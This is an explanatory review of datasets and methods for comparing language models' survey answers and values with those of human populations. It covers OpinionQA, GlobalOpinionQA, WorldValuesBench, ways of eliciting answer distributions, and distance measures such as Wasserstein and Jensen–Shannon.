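# Benchmarks and Datasets for Comparing the Values of Language Models with Those of Human Populations

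## How a model's values are compared with a population's

To compare a language model's values with a population's, researchers ask the model the kinds of questions that pollsters and psychologists ask people and, where human answers exist, measure how much the two sets of answers differ. The best-known datasets for this are OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA, WorldValuesBench, ValueBench and a group of moral-choice datasets. Researchers use them to find out whose views a model tends to express and whether it could stand in for people in a survey.

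One question in GlobalOpinionQA asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that a chat model from Anthropic gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. Among people polled on the same question, 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians chose the economy.

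### From one question to a score

Comparing a model's values with a population's takes five steps: choosing the questions, choosing the people to compare the model with, getting the model's answers, scoring the distance between its answers and theirs, and averaging the scores over the questions.

Durmus and colleagues took their multiple-choice questions from two cross-national sources. They used 2,203 from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and 353 from the World Values Survey, an academic project that interviews people in dozens of countries. Using existing surveys saves a great deal of work because experts have already settled the topics and wording, and thousands of people have already answered. But the questions were not designed for language models, and Durmus and colleagues warn that they have limited validity as a measure of one.

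The people to compare with, together with the way their answers were collected and weighted, make up the human reference. In GlobalOpinionQA it is the respondents of one country. Their answer distribution on a question $q$ is the share that falls on each option $o$:

$$P_c(o \mid q) = \frac{n_{o,c \mid q}}{n_{c \mid q}}$$

Here $n_{c \mid q}$ is the number of people in country $c$ who answered the question, and $n_{o,c \mid q}$ is the number of them who picked option $o$. The formula counts every respondent equally, although survey samples rarely match the population. Suppose a country has equal numbers of women and men, but 600 women and 400 men answer a poll, and 50% of the women and 30% of the men choose the economy. The raw share is 42%. Pollsters correct for the imbalance with survey weights, which count each man somewhat more and each woman somewhat less, and the corrected share is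 40%.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) weighted survey respondents in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions that Pew had asked its panel of US respondents, and combined the answers as $D_H(q) = \sum_h w_h F(h,q)$, where $F(h,q)$ is person $h$'s answer and the weights $w_h$ sum to one. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which studies how well models match Asian public opinion, also weights its respondents. Papers that differ in their weighting can therefore compare a model with slightly different populations, even if they all call it "the public".

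A person answering a survey question picks one option, but a single model can supply a whole distribution over the options. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token it might write next. Durmus and colleagues end their prompt partway through a sentence that announces an answer, just after an opening bracket, so that the natural next token is the letter of an option. They then read off the probabilities of the letters. Santurkar and colleagues do much the same and rescale the letters' probabilities so that they sum to one. For example, if a model gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.2 and everything else 0.2, its answer distribution is 75% A and 25% B. A distribution obtained this way is called a log-probability distribution. The main alternative is to ask the model to write out percentages for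 a group, which gives a verbalized distribution. The two can differ widely.

A distance between the two distributions then gives a score for each question. Which distance to use depends partly on whether the question is ordinal, meaning that its options have an order, as from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". OpinionQA's measure counts a near miss as better than a far one, while the measure in GlobalOpinionQA ignores the order. Last comes the average. For a model $m$, a country $c$ and $n$ questions, Durmus and colleagues compute

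$$S_{mc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n} \mathrm{Sim}\big(P_m(O_q \mid q),\, P_c(O_q \mid q)\big)$$

where $O_q$ is the set of options and Sim is one minus the distance. The result is a single number per country, convenient for drawing maps and rankings. A large miss on democracy and the economy can vanish in it among many questions on which the model and the country happen to agree.

### Why researchers compare whole distributions

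Comparing only the model's most probable answer with the public's most common one is simpler, but a model can pass this test while giving almost no probability to the answers chosen by minorities. Santurkar and colleagues found a clear case in text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. It expressed over 99% approval of Joe Biden. Its most probable answers made it look highly representative of Democrats, but real Democrats disagree with one another on most questions, and the model's answers did not reflect that disagreement.

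Comparing average answers can hide disagreement within a population. If half of a country strongly agrees with a statement and the other half strongly disagrees, the mean answer is the same as in a country where everybody is neutral. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object to the common practice of comparing averages. They argue that because groups of people and probabilistic models both have distributions over answers, it is natural to compare those distributions.

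Entropy measures how evenly answers are spread. For options with shares $p_k$, it is $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$. A question with two options has an entropy of 1 bit when people split 50–50, 0.97 at 60–40, and 0.08 at 99–1. Models' answer distributions often have low entropy. For World Values Survey questions, *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) reports an average entropy of 0.766 for human answers and between 0.17 and 0.51 for the log-probability distributions of three models.

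Some of this narrowness comes from how developers train chat models. They begin with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In instruction tuning, they train it on examples of requests with suitable responses, so that it answers a question where a base model might continue with more questions. In the next stage, training on human feedback, people rate or compare the model's responses, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. Durmus and colleagues note that models trained on human feedback tend to spread their probability over the options less evenly than base models do. Since the chatbots people use have nearly always gone through the later stages, researchers have to specify which kind of model they tested.

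Even a full distribution of answers leaves out who gave them. It shows that 41.2% of Americans chose the economy, but it doesn't show whether they were young or old, rich or poor. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that pooling a country's answers hides much of the variation within it, which is one reason OpinionQA also compares models with 60 demographic groups.

### Opinions, values and moral judgements

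Papers in this area use "opinions" and "values" almost interchangeably, but psychologists separate them. An opinion is about a particular matter, such as whether the government is doing a good job or whether headscarves should be banned. Values are more general. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) describes them as desirable goals that people apply as standards across situations, whereas attitudes are usually about a specific action or object. Two people who both value security may disagree about a police bill. A moral judgement is a verdict on whether an act is right or wrong.

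Values and moral judgements overlap. *Values* (2015), an article on the psychology of values, counts as values both principles of right and wrong and priorities, such as how much personal achievement matters relative to the good of the group. A moral judgement therefore draws on some of a person's values, but many value questions don't involve wrongdoing. Choosing between democracy and the economy is a borderline case because it means ranking two very general goods, but people may well answer with last year's prices in mind.

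The five instruments contain different kinds of questions. Those in OpinionQA are mostly about opinions, on subjects from guns to privacy and health. GlobalOpinionQA mixes all three kinds, and includes both political questions and, for instance, one on whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. *WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) draws 239 ordinal questions from the World Values Survey. These come closer to values in the psychologist's sense, with items such as how important leisure time is in the respondent's life.

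Ren, Ye and colleagues (2024) built *ValueBench* by turning statements from 44 psychometric inventories into requests for advice. Psychologists use these standard sets of statements to score a person's traits or values. The MoralChoice survey, from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), instead describes situations and offers two actions for each. Some scenarios are easy, such as a driver who can wait for a pedestrian or run him over, and others are hard, such as a terminally ill mother who asks her child to help her die.

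ValueBench and MoralChoice can show what a model favours and where models differ, but neither supplies a population's answers. In ValueBench, Ren and colleagues have another language model rate each free-text reply from 0 to 10. In MoralChoice, Scherrer and colleagues had three annotators confirm that one action was clearly better in each easy scenario. To measure how far a model is from a population such as the French or American Catholics, researchers would first have to put the questions to that population.

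### Default answers, steered answers and knowledge of a group

A language model's own views, its ability to imitate members of a group, and its knowledge of the group's survey results are easy to confuse, because all three are expressed as a distribution over the same answer options. The difference is clearer in a political reporter, who may hold one view, be able to imitate a voter of the opposite party convincingly, and know the latest poll figures. Nobody would take the reporter's knowledge of the polls as evidence of the reporter's own view.

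A model's default answer is the one it gives when the prompt contains only the question and doesn't mention a group. The democracy figure of 1.35% is based on default answers. Steering means prompting the model to answer as a member of a named group or country. Santurkar and colleagues told models, for example, to pretend to be a Democrat. Knowledge of a group is the ability to say how its members answer without pretending to be one of them. OpinionQA covers default and steered answers. WorldValuesBench gives the model a person's country, education and type of residence and asks it to predict that person's rating, so a good result shows knowledge of how such people answer but doesn't show the model's own leaning. ValueBench's advice questions and MoralChoice test default answers.

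GlobalOpinionQA is harder to classify. Besides its default prompt, it uses "How would someone from [country] answer the following question", which Durmus and colleagues treat partly as a test of how steerable the model is. Read literally, however, the prompt asks for a prediction about one unspecified person. Giving the most common answer every time would make that prediction right as often as possible, so a lopsided distribution under this prompt does not prove that the model lacks information about minority opinions.

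Several experiments show that a model's answers about a group depend on how they are elicited. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked five models both to write out a group's percentages and to simulate 30 answers from that group. For every model, the simulated answers were further from the real distribution, with an error 9% to 44% larger. Liu and colleagues compared the most common answer in a model's written percentages for a group with the answer the model was most likely to give when prompted to answer for that group. The two differed on 37% of World Values Survey questions, averaged over three models.

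Newer models show the same sensitivity to how the question is asked. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four models on 101 World Values Survey questions in 13 combinations of language and country. GPT-5.4's default answers were about 0.34 from the human distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the model that the user came from the country in question reduced that distance by only 0.007. Asking it to answer as a person from there reduced it by 0.031, and asking it to predict such a person's answer reduced it by 0.073. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the three prompts had nearly the same effect, with reductions of 0.018 to 0.019. Because the experiment took a single answer per question and prompt, these results reflect how well a model finds a group's typical answer and cannot show whether it would reproduce the group's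 disagreements.

Whether a base model or its tuned version comes closer to a population can depend on the task. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions on 59 Pew questions about the economy in *Emulate or Estimate?*. When the models answered as individual respondents in an interview, the base models came closer to the real distribution of answers in every comparison. When asked directly for the percentages, the tuned versions did better in two of the three pairs. Earlier studies disagreed about whether language models can imitate a public, and Grief-Albert and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from treating these two tasks as one.

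### Whether a match is the goal

Santurkar and colleagues explicitly ask people not to try to maximize OpinionQA scores, even though a scale from bad to perfect encourages it. They call OpinionQA "a probe rather than a benchmark", a tool for noticing whom a model misrepresents. Matching some groups closely would mean reproducing racist views, and no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion at once. Durmus and colleagues likewise make no claim about how much a model should resemble any country.

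The right standard depends on what the model is for. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) aims for the closest possible match with a population, with cheaper polling and research among the intended uses. That is clearly the right standard for a simulated survey, but a much stranger one for an assistant. Over many conversations, a chatbot that matched Americans perfectly on the democracy question would tell about two in five users that a strong economy matters more than democracy, and most of the others that democracy matters more. Sorensen and colleagues, who support distributional comparisons, point out that a model built to match a population will also repeat its harmful opinions as often as people hold them. They add that it is unclear which population should be the target for general-purpose systems like ChatGPT, which people use all over the world.

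## Getting a distribution of answers from a model

A model's score against any human population depends heavily on how the researcher obtains its distribution of answers. The four common methods are reading the probabilities of the option letters, asking the same question many times, asking for a list of simulated answers in one output, and asking for percentages. Meister and colleagues tried three of them on GPT-4 with the same survey questions and groups, and its average error ranged from 0.229 to 0.550. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move for two distributions to match. Giving every option the same probability had an error of 0.363.

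### Reading the probabilities of the option letters

Model interfaces usually report probabilities as natural logarithms, which is where the log-probability distribution gets its name. If $\ell_o$ is the value reported for the letter of option $o$, rescaling the letters to sum to one gives:

$$P_m(o \mid q) = \frac{e^{\ell_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\ell_{o'}}}$$

Many surveys also let people refuse to answer. Santurkar and colleagues leave the refusal option out of this sum because refusing has no place on a scale that runs from "a great deal" to "not at all". They compute a separate refusal probability instead. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.2, C 0.1, the letter for refusal 0.1, and all other tokens 0.1. Its answer distribution is then 62.5% A, 25% B and 12.5% C, and its refusal probability is 0.1 out of the 0.9 given to all four options, or 11%. A model that nearly always refuses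 therefore still gets a full answer distribution, calculated from the small probability it gives to the other options.

Rescaling can mislead in the same way when a model is likely to start with a word instead of a letter. If a chat model almost always begins "My answer is", the letters may share only 0.3% of the probability, and rescaling turns 0.002 for A and 0.001 for B into 67% and 33%. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, tested two remedies: writing "My answer is" on the model's behalf and reading the next token, and blocking every token that doesn't belong to a valid option. Base models seem to need neither, provided the prompt ends just before the letter. For *SimBench*, a large benchmark of simulated human answers, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found that even a base model with half a billion parameters put as much as 98% of its probability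 on the option letters.

Commercial interfaces hide most of the token probabilities. OpenAI's returns only the 20 most probable tokens, and Anthropic's returned none when Meister and colleagues ran their tests, so the log-probability results from those tests don't cover Claude models. A list of 20 is usually enough for a handful of lettered options, because a letter missing from it cannot be more probable than the twentieth token. Long lists of options are harder to handle. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which covers travel destinations, estimates that a full distribution over 300 airports requires 300 to 900 runs of the model, since a name can take several tokens.

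### Asking the same question many times

Repeated sampling needs no access to probabilities. The researcher asks the same question repeatedly in fresh conversations and counts the answers. If the model replies with a single letter, and the software picks each token in proportion to its probability, sampling estimates the same distribution as the log-probabilities, with added noise. For an option with a true share $p$, the standard error after $n$ answers is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or 5 percentage points for a 50% option after 100 answers. Sampling is more useful when the model reasons or writes a paragraph before it answers, because the result then depends on more than one token.

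Repeating the question does not correct a lopsided distribution of answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, and it chose A in all 200 attempts. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of attempts.

A setting called temperature can make a model's choices more varied. At temperature $T$, the software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution, while those near 0 leave only the top token. But in some of the tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o's first choice was more than a million times as probable as its second. Flattening that to a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and the interface allows at most 2.

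Researchers who simulate a public usually vary the person described in the prompt, hoping this will produce the missing disagreement. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and party, and asked them 100 OpinionQA questions. When they repeated a sample of persona–question pairs 50 times each, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time in 57% of the pairs. Real people who share all six traits still disagree, so one fixed answer per persona leaves out some of the real variation. The pooled answers were at a distance of 0.46 from the real distribution. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question did not help (0.48), but asking GPT-4o once for the percentages gave a distance of 0.22.

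The narrowness grows with training. Jang and colleagues asked OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every training stage, to sample from a set of artificial distributions. The base model's average error was 0.236, and it rose at each of three later stages, to 0.442. Extra training on ordinary text and code had no such effect on another model. For people who need a separate answer from each simulated respondent, Jang and colleagues propose shuffling the options and rewording the question between attempts, which cut the OpinionQA error from 0.46 to 0.36. This is a partial and slightly odd fix, since it relies on the model's sensitivity to details that shouldn't matter.

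### Asking for the whole distribution at once

In the third method, the model writes many simulated answers in one output. Meister and colleagues asked for 30, in the form "ABBBAABD…", and counted the letters. The answers are not independent, because the model can take into account the letters it has already written and, for example, add a B after a long run of As. The drawback is that 30 answers make a coarse sample. Even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. Weaker models also struggled with the format, and Llama-3-8B followed it only 45% of the time.

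Asking for a verbalized distribution is simpler because it takes one request and no sampling. The researcher only has to rescale the percentages if they don't add up to 100. But the percentages the model writes need not match the probabilities with which it would pick A or B if asked to choose.

### How the methods compare

Meister and colleagues first compared the methods on a task that requires no knowledge of public opinion. They told a model that a coin lands heads with a given probability and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to "H" and "T" were far from the stated ones. When the model instead wrote out 30 flips, or stated the percentages, it came much closer. Missing information didn't cause the error on the coin task, so a large error in a model's log-probabilities on a survey question doesn't prove that the model lacks information about the group.

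Their main experiment used three sets of questions. The first was 100 questions from OpinionQA on which demographic groups often disagree, with answers from Democrats, Republicans, men, women, and Black and white Americans. The second was 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which countries differ. For the third, they asked 346 people how likely they were to read books from a set of 235, a subject in which political leanings show only indirectly.

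They steered the models in two ways. Persona steering only names the group, while few-shot steering also gives five similar questions with the group's real answer distributions. The errors below are averages over all three datasets and both kinds of steering.

| Model | Percentages | 30 answers | Option letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
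| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Every log-probability result is worse than the uniform baseline of 0.363. GPT-4 had the largest error of any model when measured by log-probabilities and one of the smallest when it wrote out percentages, so changing the method can reverse a ranking of models.

Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap, and express it as a percentage of the first. For GPT-4 it is 0.278/0.229 − 1, or about 21%. Some of that may be sampling noise, because even a model that sampled perfectly from its own stated percentages would have some added error with only 30 simulated answers. Sampling noise can't explain the errors in the log-probability column, which involves no sampling.

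Much of GPT-4's log-probability error came from overconfidence. When the researchers flattened its probabilities with the best-fitting temperature, the error fell from 0.550 to 0.273. The same correction reduced Llama 3's error only from 0.495 to 0.469. The researchers needed the human answers to find the best temperature, so this method can't predict a population whose answers are unknown.

Few-shot steering beat persona steering for every model except GPT-3.5. Given only the label "Democrat", the models exaggerated how much Democrats like to read. On average they gave a 13% chance that a Democrat would be "very unlikely" to read a given book, when the real figure was 33%. Giving the models real examples reduced the error considerably.

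Meister and colleagues also paid crowd workers to estimate the percentages for OpinionQA and the books. The workers' error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 on the same two datasets. The researchers do not find GPT-4's lower error encouraging, since nobody would replace a survey with people's guesses about how others would answer it.

Later work has mostly confirmed that asking a model for percentages works better than sampling its answers. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks from behavioural science, finds this for most general-purpose models, but models trained specifically on records of human behaviour tend to do better when sampled. Centaur-70B, for example, ranked second when researchers sampled its answers and last when they asked it for distributions. Newer models are also better at stating percentages. On the economic questions that Grief-Albert and colleagues used,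 Claude Opus 4.6's percentages differed from the public's answers by 0.142, about half the uniform baseline's 0.271.

### When the stated percentages and the model's own choice disagree

Liu and colleagues argue that a verbalized distribution can score well without describing how the model behaves. They point out that the two methods disagree about the top answer on 37% of World Values Survey questions. On those questions, a model at temperature 0, which always gives its most probable answer, would never give the answer to which it assigned the highest percentage.

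Alignment scores were higher when the models stated percentages (verbalized distributions) than when the distributions came from log-probabilities. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the three models' average scores over 66 countries and regions were between 0.843 and 0.875 for verbalized distributions and between 0.765 and 0.804 for log-probabilities. But neither method had a clear lead when Liu and colleagues measured only how far a model's top answer was from the public's most common one. Asking for percentages therefore helps match the spread of the public's answers more than it helps identify the most common answer.

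The main experiments covered six models on the three datasets of Meister and colleagues. Human answers had an average entropy of 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. Distributions from log-probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.32, and verbalized distributions were slightly too flat, at 0.85.

Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two:

$$D = w\,D_{\text{letters}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{stated}}$$

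The weight $w$ on the letter probabilities lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that, on a question about the importance of family, a model's letter probabilities are 21% A, 65% B, 10% C and 4% D, and its stated percentages are 40, 35, 15 and 10. The two disagree about the top answer. With $w = 0.2$, the mixture is about 36% A, 41% B, 14% C and 9% D. B now ranks first, as it does in the model's actual choices, and the other three values stay close to the stated percentages.

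To choose the weight, they penalize both the mixture's distance from the stated percentages and any lead that another option holds over the model's most probable answer. A constant $\lambda$ sets how much the second penalty counts. Because every question in a dataset shares one weight, the mixture doesn't always rank the model's most probable answer first. It did so on 95.6% of questions, compared with 71.6% for the stated percentages alone, but its error against the human answers was larger, at 0.338 instead of 0.288.

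Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much one cares about each measure. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ by subtracting the error from the agreement rate, which weights the two equally, and there is no deep reason to do so. Calculating the error also requires human answers, although weights fitted on one dataset worked well on the others. The mixture matches human entropy closely (0.73), but its percentages are neither the rates at which the model gives each answer nor the model's estimate of how the group answers.

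### Evidence from larger comparisons

Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods using 32 million simulated responses from ten open-weight models. They gave each model a description of a real survey respondent and asked it to predict that person's answer. The data came from the 2016 US election, the German elections of 2017 and 2025, and a Pew survey on social change. Three methods took the answer from token probabilities. Two made the model pick one valid option, in one case after writing out its reasoning. Another asked the model for percentages for the options. In the last two, the model wrote freely and then classified its own text, either as one option or as percentages.

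Making the model pick one option was the best way to predict individuals on the three election surveys. Having it give percentages was the best or nearly the best way to match the answers of subgroups, such as women or the residents of a state, on every survey. Compared with the usual method of reading the first token, percentages lowered the total variation distance by 0.22 on the 2017 German data and 0.30 on the 2025 data. The reduction on the US election was only 0.03, too small to distinguish from chance. Having the model write out its reasoning did not consistently help.

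The token-probability methods were also fragile. Ahnert and colleagues presented the options with and without letters, and in both orders, then measured how well the answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the largest models, first-token readings scored 0.27, percentages 0.60 and a forced choice 0.74. They advise against using token probabilities to simulate survey respondents. However, they tested only tuned models, and they distinguish simulating respondents from evaluating the model itself.

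SimBench covers more kinds of behaviour. Hu and colleagues put 20 datasets into one format, from opinion polls to economic choices, and tested 45 models on 7,167 questions about broad populations and 6,343 about specific groups. The score compares a model's distribution $Q$ with the human distribution $P$ and the uniform distribution $U$:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TV}(P,U)}\right)$$

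A perfect match scores 100, and a model no better than the uniform baseline scores 0. The score uses the denominator's average over the dataset, because the denominator for a single question is close to zero when people split evenly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, but its results varied widely by subject: 67 on OpinionQA, 44 on GlobalOpinionQA, and −38 on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Ten models scored below 0. More reasoning before the answer made little difference. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the top score doesn't show what current AI can do.

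Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from base models and asked tuned models for percentages. They defend this choice by showing that every tuned model they checked did better with percentages, and that many scored far below 0 with token probabilities. In their best-known result, across 13 pairs of models, the tuned version scored up to 40 points higher than its base model on questions where people largely agree, and lower where people are most divided. Because the two versions were also tested with different methods, this comparison cannot fully separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the method. Grief-Albert and colleagues avoided the problem by applying the same two tasks to both kinds of model.

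### Choosing a method

To measure a model's own answers, researchers should read the probabilities of the option letters under a default prompt, or sample repeatedly if the interface hides them. A very concentrated result is then a finding about the model. If a chatbot picks the economy over democracy 1.35% of the time, its users will get that answer about once in 74 conversations, even if it could accurately describe a divided public. If the model reasons before answering, researchers should repeat both the reasoning and the answer, because the letter probabilities after one chain of reasoning mostly reflect that chain. Asking the model to state percentages is a poor way to measure its own answers, since those percentages describe how people answer. Their accuracy also depends on whether the prompt specifies a group. On OpinionQA, GPT-4's stated percentages were at a distance of 0.400 from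 the groups' real answers when the prompt named no group, and 0.181 when it steered the model toward the group.

To simulate a group, a researcher has to generate individual answers and check that they vary as people's do. Base models are better at this than tuned ones, as they were in the interviews by Grief-Albert and colleagues, who used another model to sort the free-text replies into the survey's options. Differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans were about 70% of their real size in base models and twice their real size in tuned models. For tuned models, Meister and colleagues suggest asking the model for percentages and using ordinary software to draw answers at random from them.

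That workaround gets the proportions right for each question but loses the correlations between answers to different questions. Suppose 40% of people have credit-card debt and 30% have a car loan. Drawing the answers independently would give both debts to 12% of simulated people, while the true figure could be anything from 0% to 30%. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) uses the same pair of debts as an example and recommends testing the combinations of answers that a study will rely on.

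Asking for percentages is clearly the best of the four methods for finding out what a model knows about a group. Even on the 25 OpinionQA questions that GPT-4o described worst, Jang and colleagues measured a lower error for its percentages (0.34) than for its sampled answers (0.49). The numbers are still not safe to use without a real poll. In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, probabilities meant to match a specific survey population came close on some answers and missed others by up to 23.5 percentage points.

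## Scoring the distance between human and model answers

A distance turns two answer distributions into one number, and different distances can give different results for which of two models is closer to the public. Researchers have not settled on one. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, lists 25 earlier studies that put survey questions to language models. Together, the studies that compare the models with people use eight kinds of measure, including plain accuracy and a statistic from population genetics.

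### The main distances

Let $p_k$ be the share of people who choose option $k$, and $q_k$ the share that the model gives it. Total variation distance, which Meister and colleagues and Hu and colleagues use, is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k-q_k|$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common.

Kullback–Leibler divergence comes from information theory:

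$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k p_k\log_2\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average number of extra bits per answer needed to encode people's answers with a code optimized for the model's. If the model gives zero probability to an option that even one person chose, the divergence is infinite. It also depends on the direction of the comparison. In Libovický's figures for the World Values Survey, the divergence between American and British answers is 0.07 in one direction and 0.15 in the other.

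Jensen–Shannon distance avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $M=\frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M)}$$

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), which compares models with 100 people's judgements on each item, prefers the Jensen–Shannon distance to Kullback–Leibler divergence because it is symmetric and stays between 0 and 1. GlobalOpinionQA's similarity score is one minus this distance. *CultureBank* (2024), a cultural knowledge project that reuses the GlobalOpinionQA dataset, gives the same formula.

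*Mind the Gap* reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the same formula without the square root. Papers abbreviate both the distance and the divergence as JSD, but a distance of 0.20 is a divergence of 0.04, so "one minus JSD" can be 0.80 or 0.96 for the same pair of distributions. The score also depends on the base of the logarithm, since the largest possible distance is 1 with base 2 but 0.83 with natural logarithms.

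Wasserstein distance is the only one of the four that uses the order of the options. With $N$ equally spaced options, and $F(k)$ for the total share on options 1 to $k$, it is

$$W(P,Q)=\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)\right|$$

Each term is the amount of probability that has to cross the gap between option $k$ and the next one.

| Dataset | Distance | Answers with no place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
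| OpinionQA | Wasserstein, divided by $N-1$ | Leaves out "refused" and puts hedging answers in the middle |
| WorldValuesBench | Wasserstein, on answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | Leaves out "don't know" and "no answer" |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Jensen–Shannon | Keeps "don't know" as an ordinary option |

### OpinionQA's alignment score

Santurkar and colleagues number each question's options from 1 to $N$, divide the Wasserstein distance by $N-1$ and subtract the result from one. The alignment score is the average over all $n$ questions, where $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the people's and the model's answer distributions on question $i$:

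$$\text{Alignment score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{W(P_i,Q_i)}{N-1}\right)$$

The largest possible Wasserstein distance is $N-1$, which occurs when one distribution puts all its probability on the first option and the other puts all of it on the last. Dividing the distance by $N-1$ gives every question the same range, from 0 to 1, regardless of how many options it has. On a question with only two options, the rescaled distance equals the total variation distance, because any probability that moves between the options moves a distance of 1.

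The score leaves out refusals, so a model could match the public's opinions closely while refusing far more or less often than people do. Santurkar and colleagues found that models tuned on human feedback refused as little as 1–2% of the time in this format.

Hedging answers such as "neither" or "about the same" belong in the middle of the scale, but surveys often list them last. Santurkar and colleagues place them at the average of the other options' positions. For "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad", the positions are 1, 2 and 1.5. The divisor for such a question should be 1, the full length of that scale. If it were $N-1=2$, as a literal reading of the formula suggests, no score could fall below 0.5. Zhao and colleagues instead reorder the answers before numbering them.

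### A worked example

Suppose 40% of people choose option 1, 30% option 2, 20% option 3 and 10% option 4. One model always picks option 1, another always picks option 2, and a uniform respondent picks each option 25% of the time.

| Respondent | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon distance | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always option 1 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Always option 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
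| Uniform | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.83 |

Lower is better in the first two columns of numbers, and higher is better in the last. To turn the first model's answers into the public's, 30% of the probability must move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps. The Wasserstein distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0, and the alignment score is 1 − 1.0/3, or 0.67. For the second model, 40% must move one step down, 20% one step up and 10% two steps up. The distance is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the score is 0.73.

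Total variation and Jensen–Shannon distance rate the model that always picks option 1 as closer to the public, while the alignment score, which is based on Wasserstein distance, rates the model that always picks option 2 as closer. Among models that always give a single answer, the first two measures are lowest for the one that gives the public's most common answer, here option 1, while Wasserstein distance is lowest for the one that gives the median answer, here option 2.

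The uniform respondent scores better than both models on every measure, although it contains no information about the public. Kullback–Leibler divergence from the public to the respondent exaggerates the gap further. It is 0.15 bits for the uniform respondent and infinite for both models, because each model gives zero probability to options that people chose.

### Whether the order of the options should count

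Zhao and colleagues object to measures that ignore the order of the answer options. If everybody answers 1 on a ten-point scale, a model that always answers 2 is clearly better than one that always answers 10. Yet for both models, total variation and Jensen–Shannon distance are 1 and Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. The rescaled Wasserstein distance is 0.11 for the first model and 1 for the second. Santurkar and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance for the same reason.

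This argument is strong for rating scales, and Zhao and colleagues kept only ordinal questions, but GlobalOpinionQA has other kinds too. One question asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, not a moral issue, or dependent on the situation. If these answers were numbered from 1 to 4, mistaking "acceptable" for "depends on the situation" would count as an error three times as large as mistaking it for "unacceptable". A measure that ignores order is better for a question like this. Durmus and colleagues say their method doesn't depend on which measure is used, so a researcher could switch to Wasserstein distance for the ordinal questions alone.

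Even on a true rating scale, Wasserstein distance requires an assumption about how far apart the options are. Numbering them 1, 2, 3 and 4 makes the step from "strongly agree" to "agree" as large as the step from "agree" to "disagree", although only the second moves from agreement to disagreement. Zhao and colleagues say only that one can "arguably" treat the options as evenly spaced.

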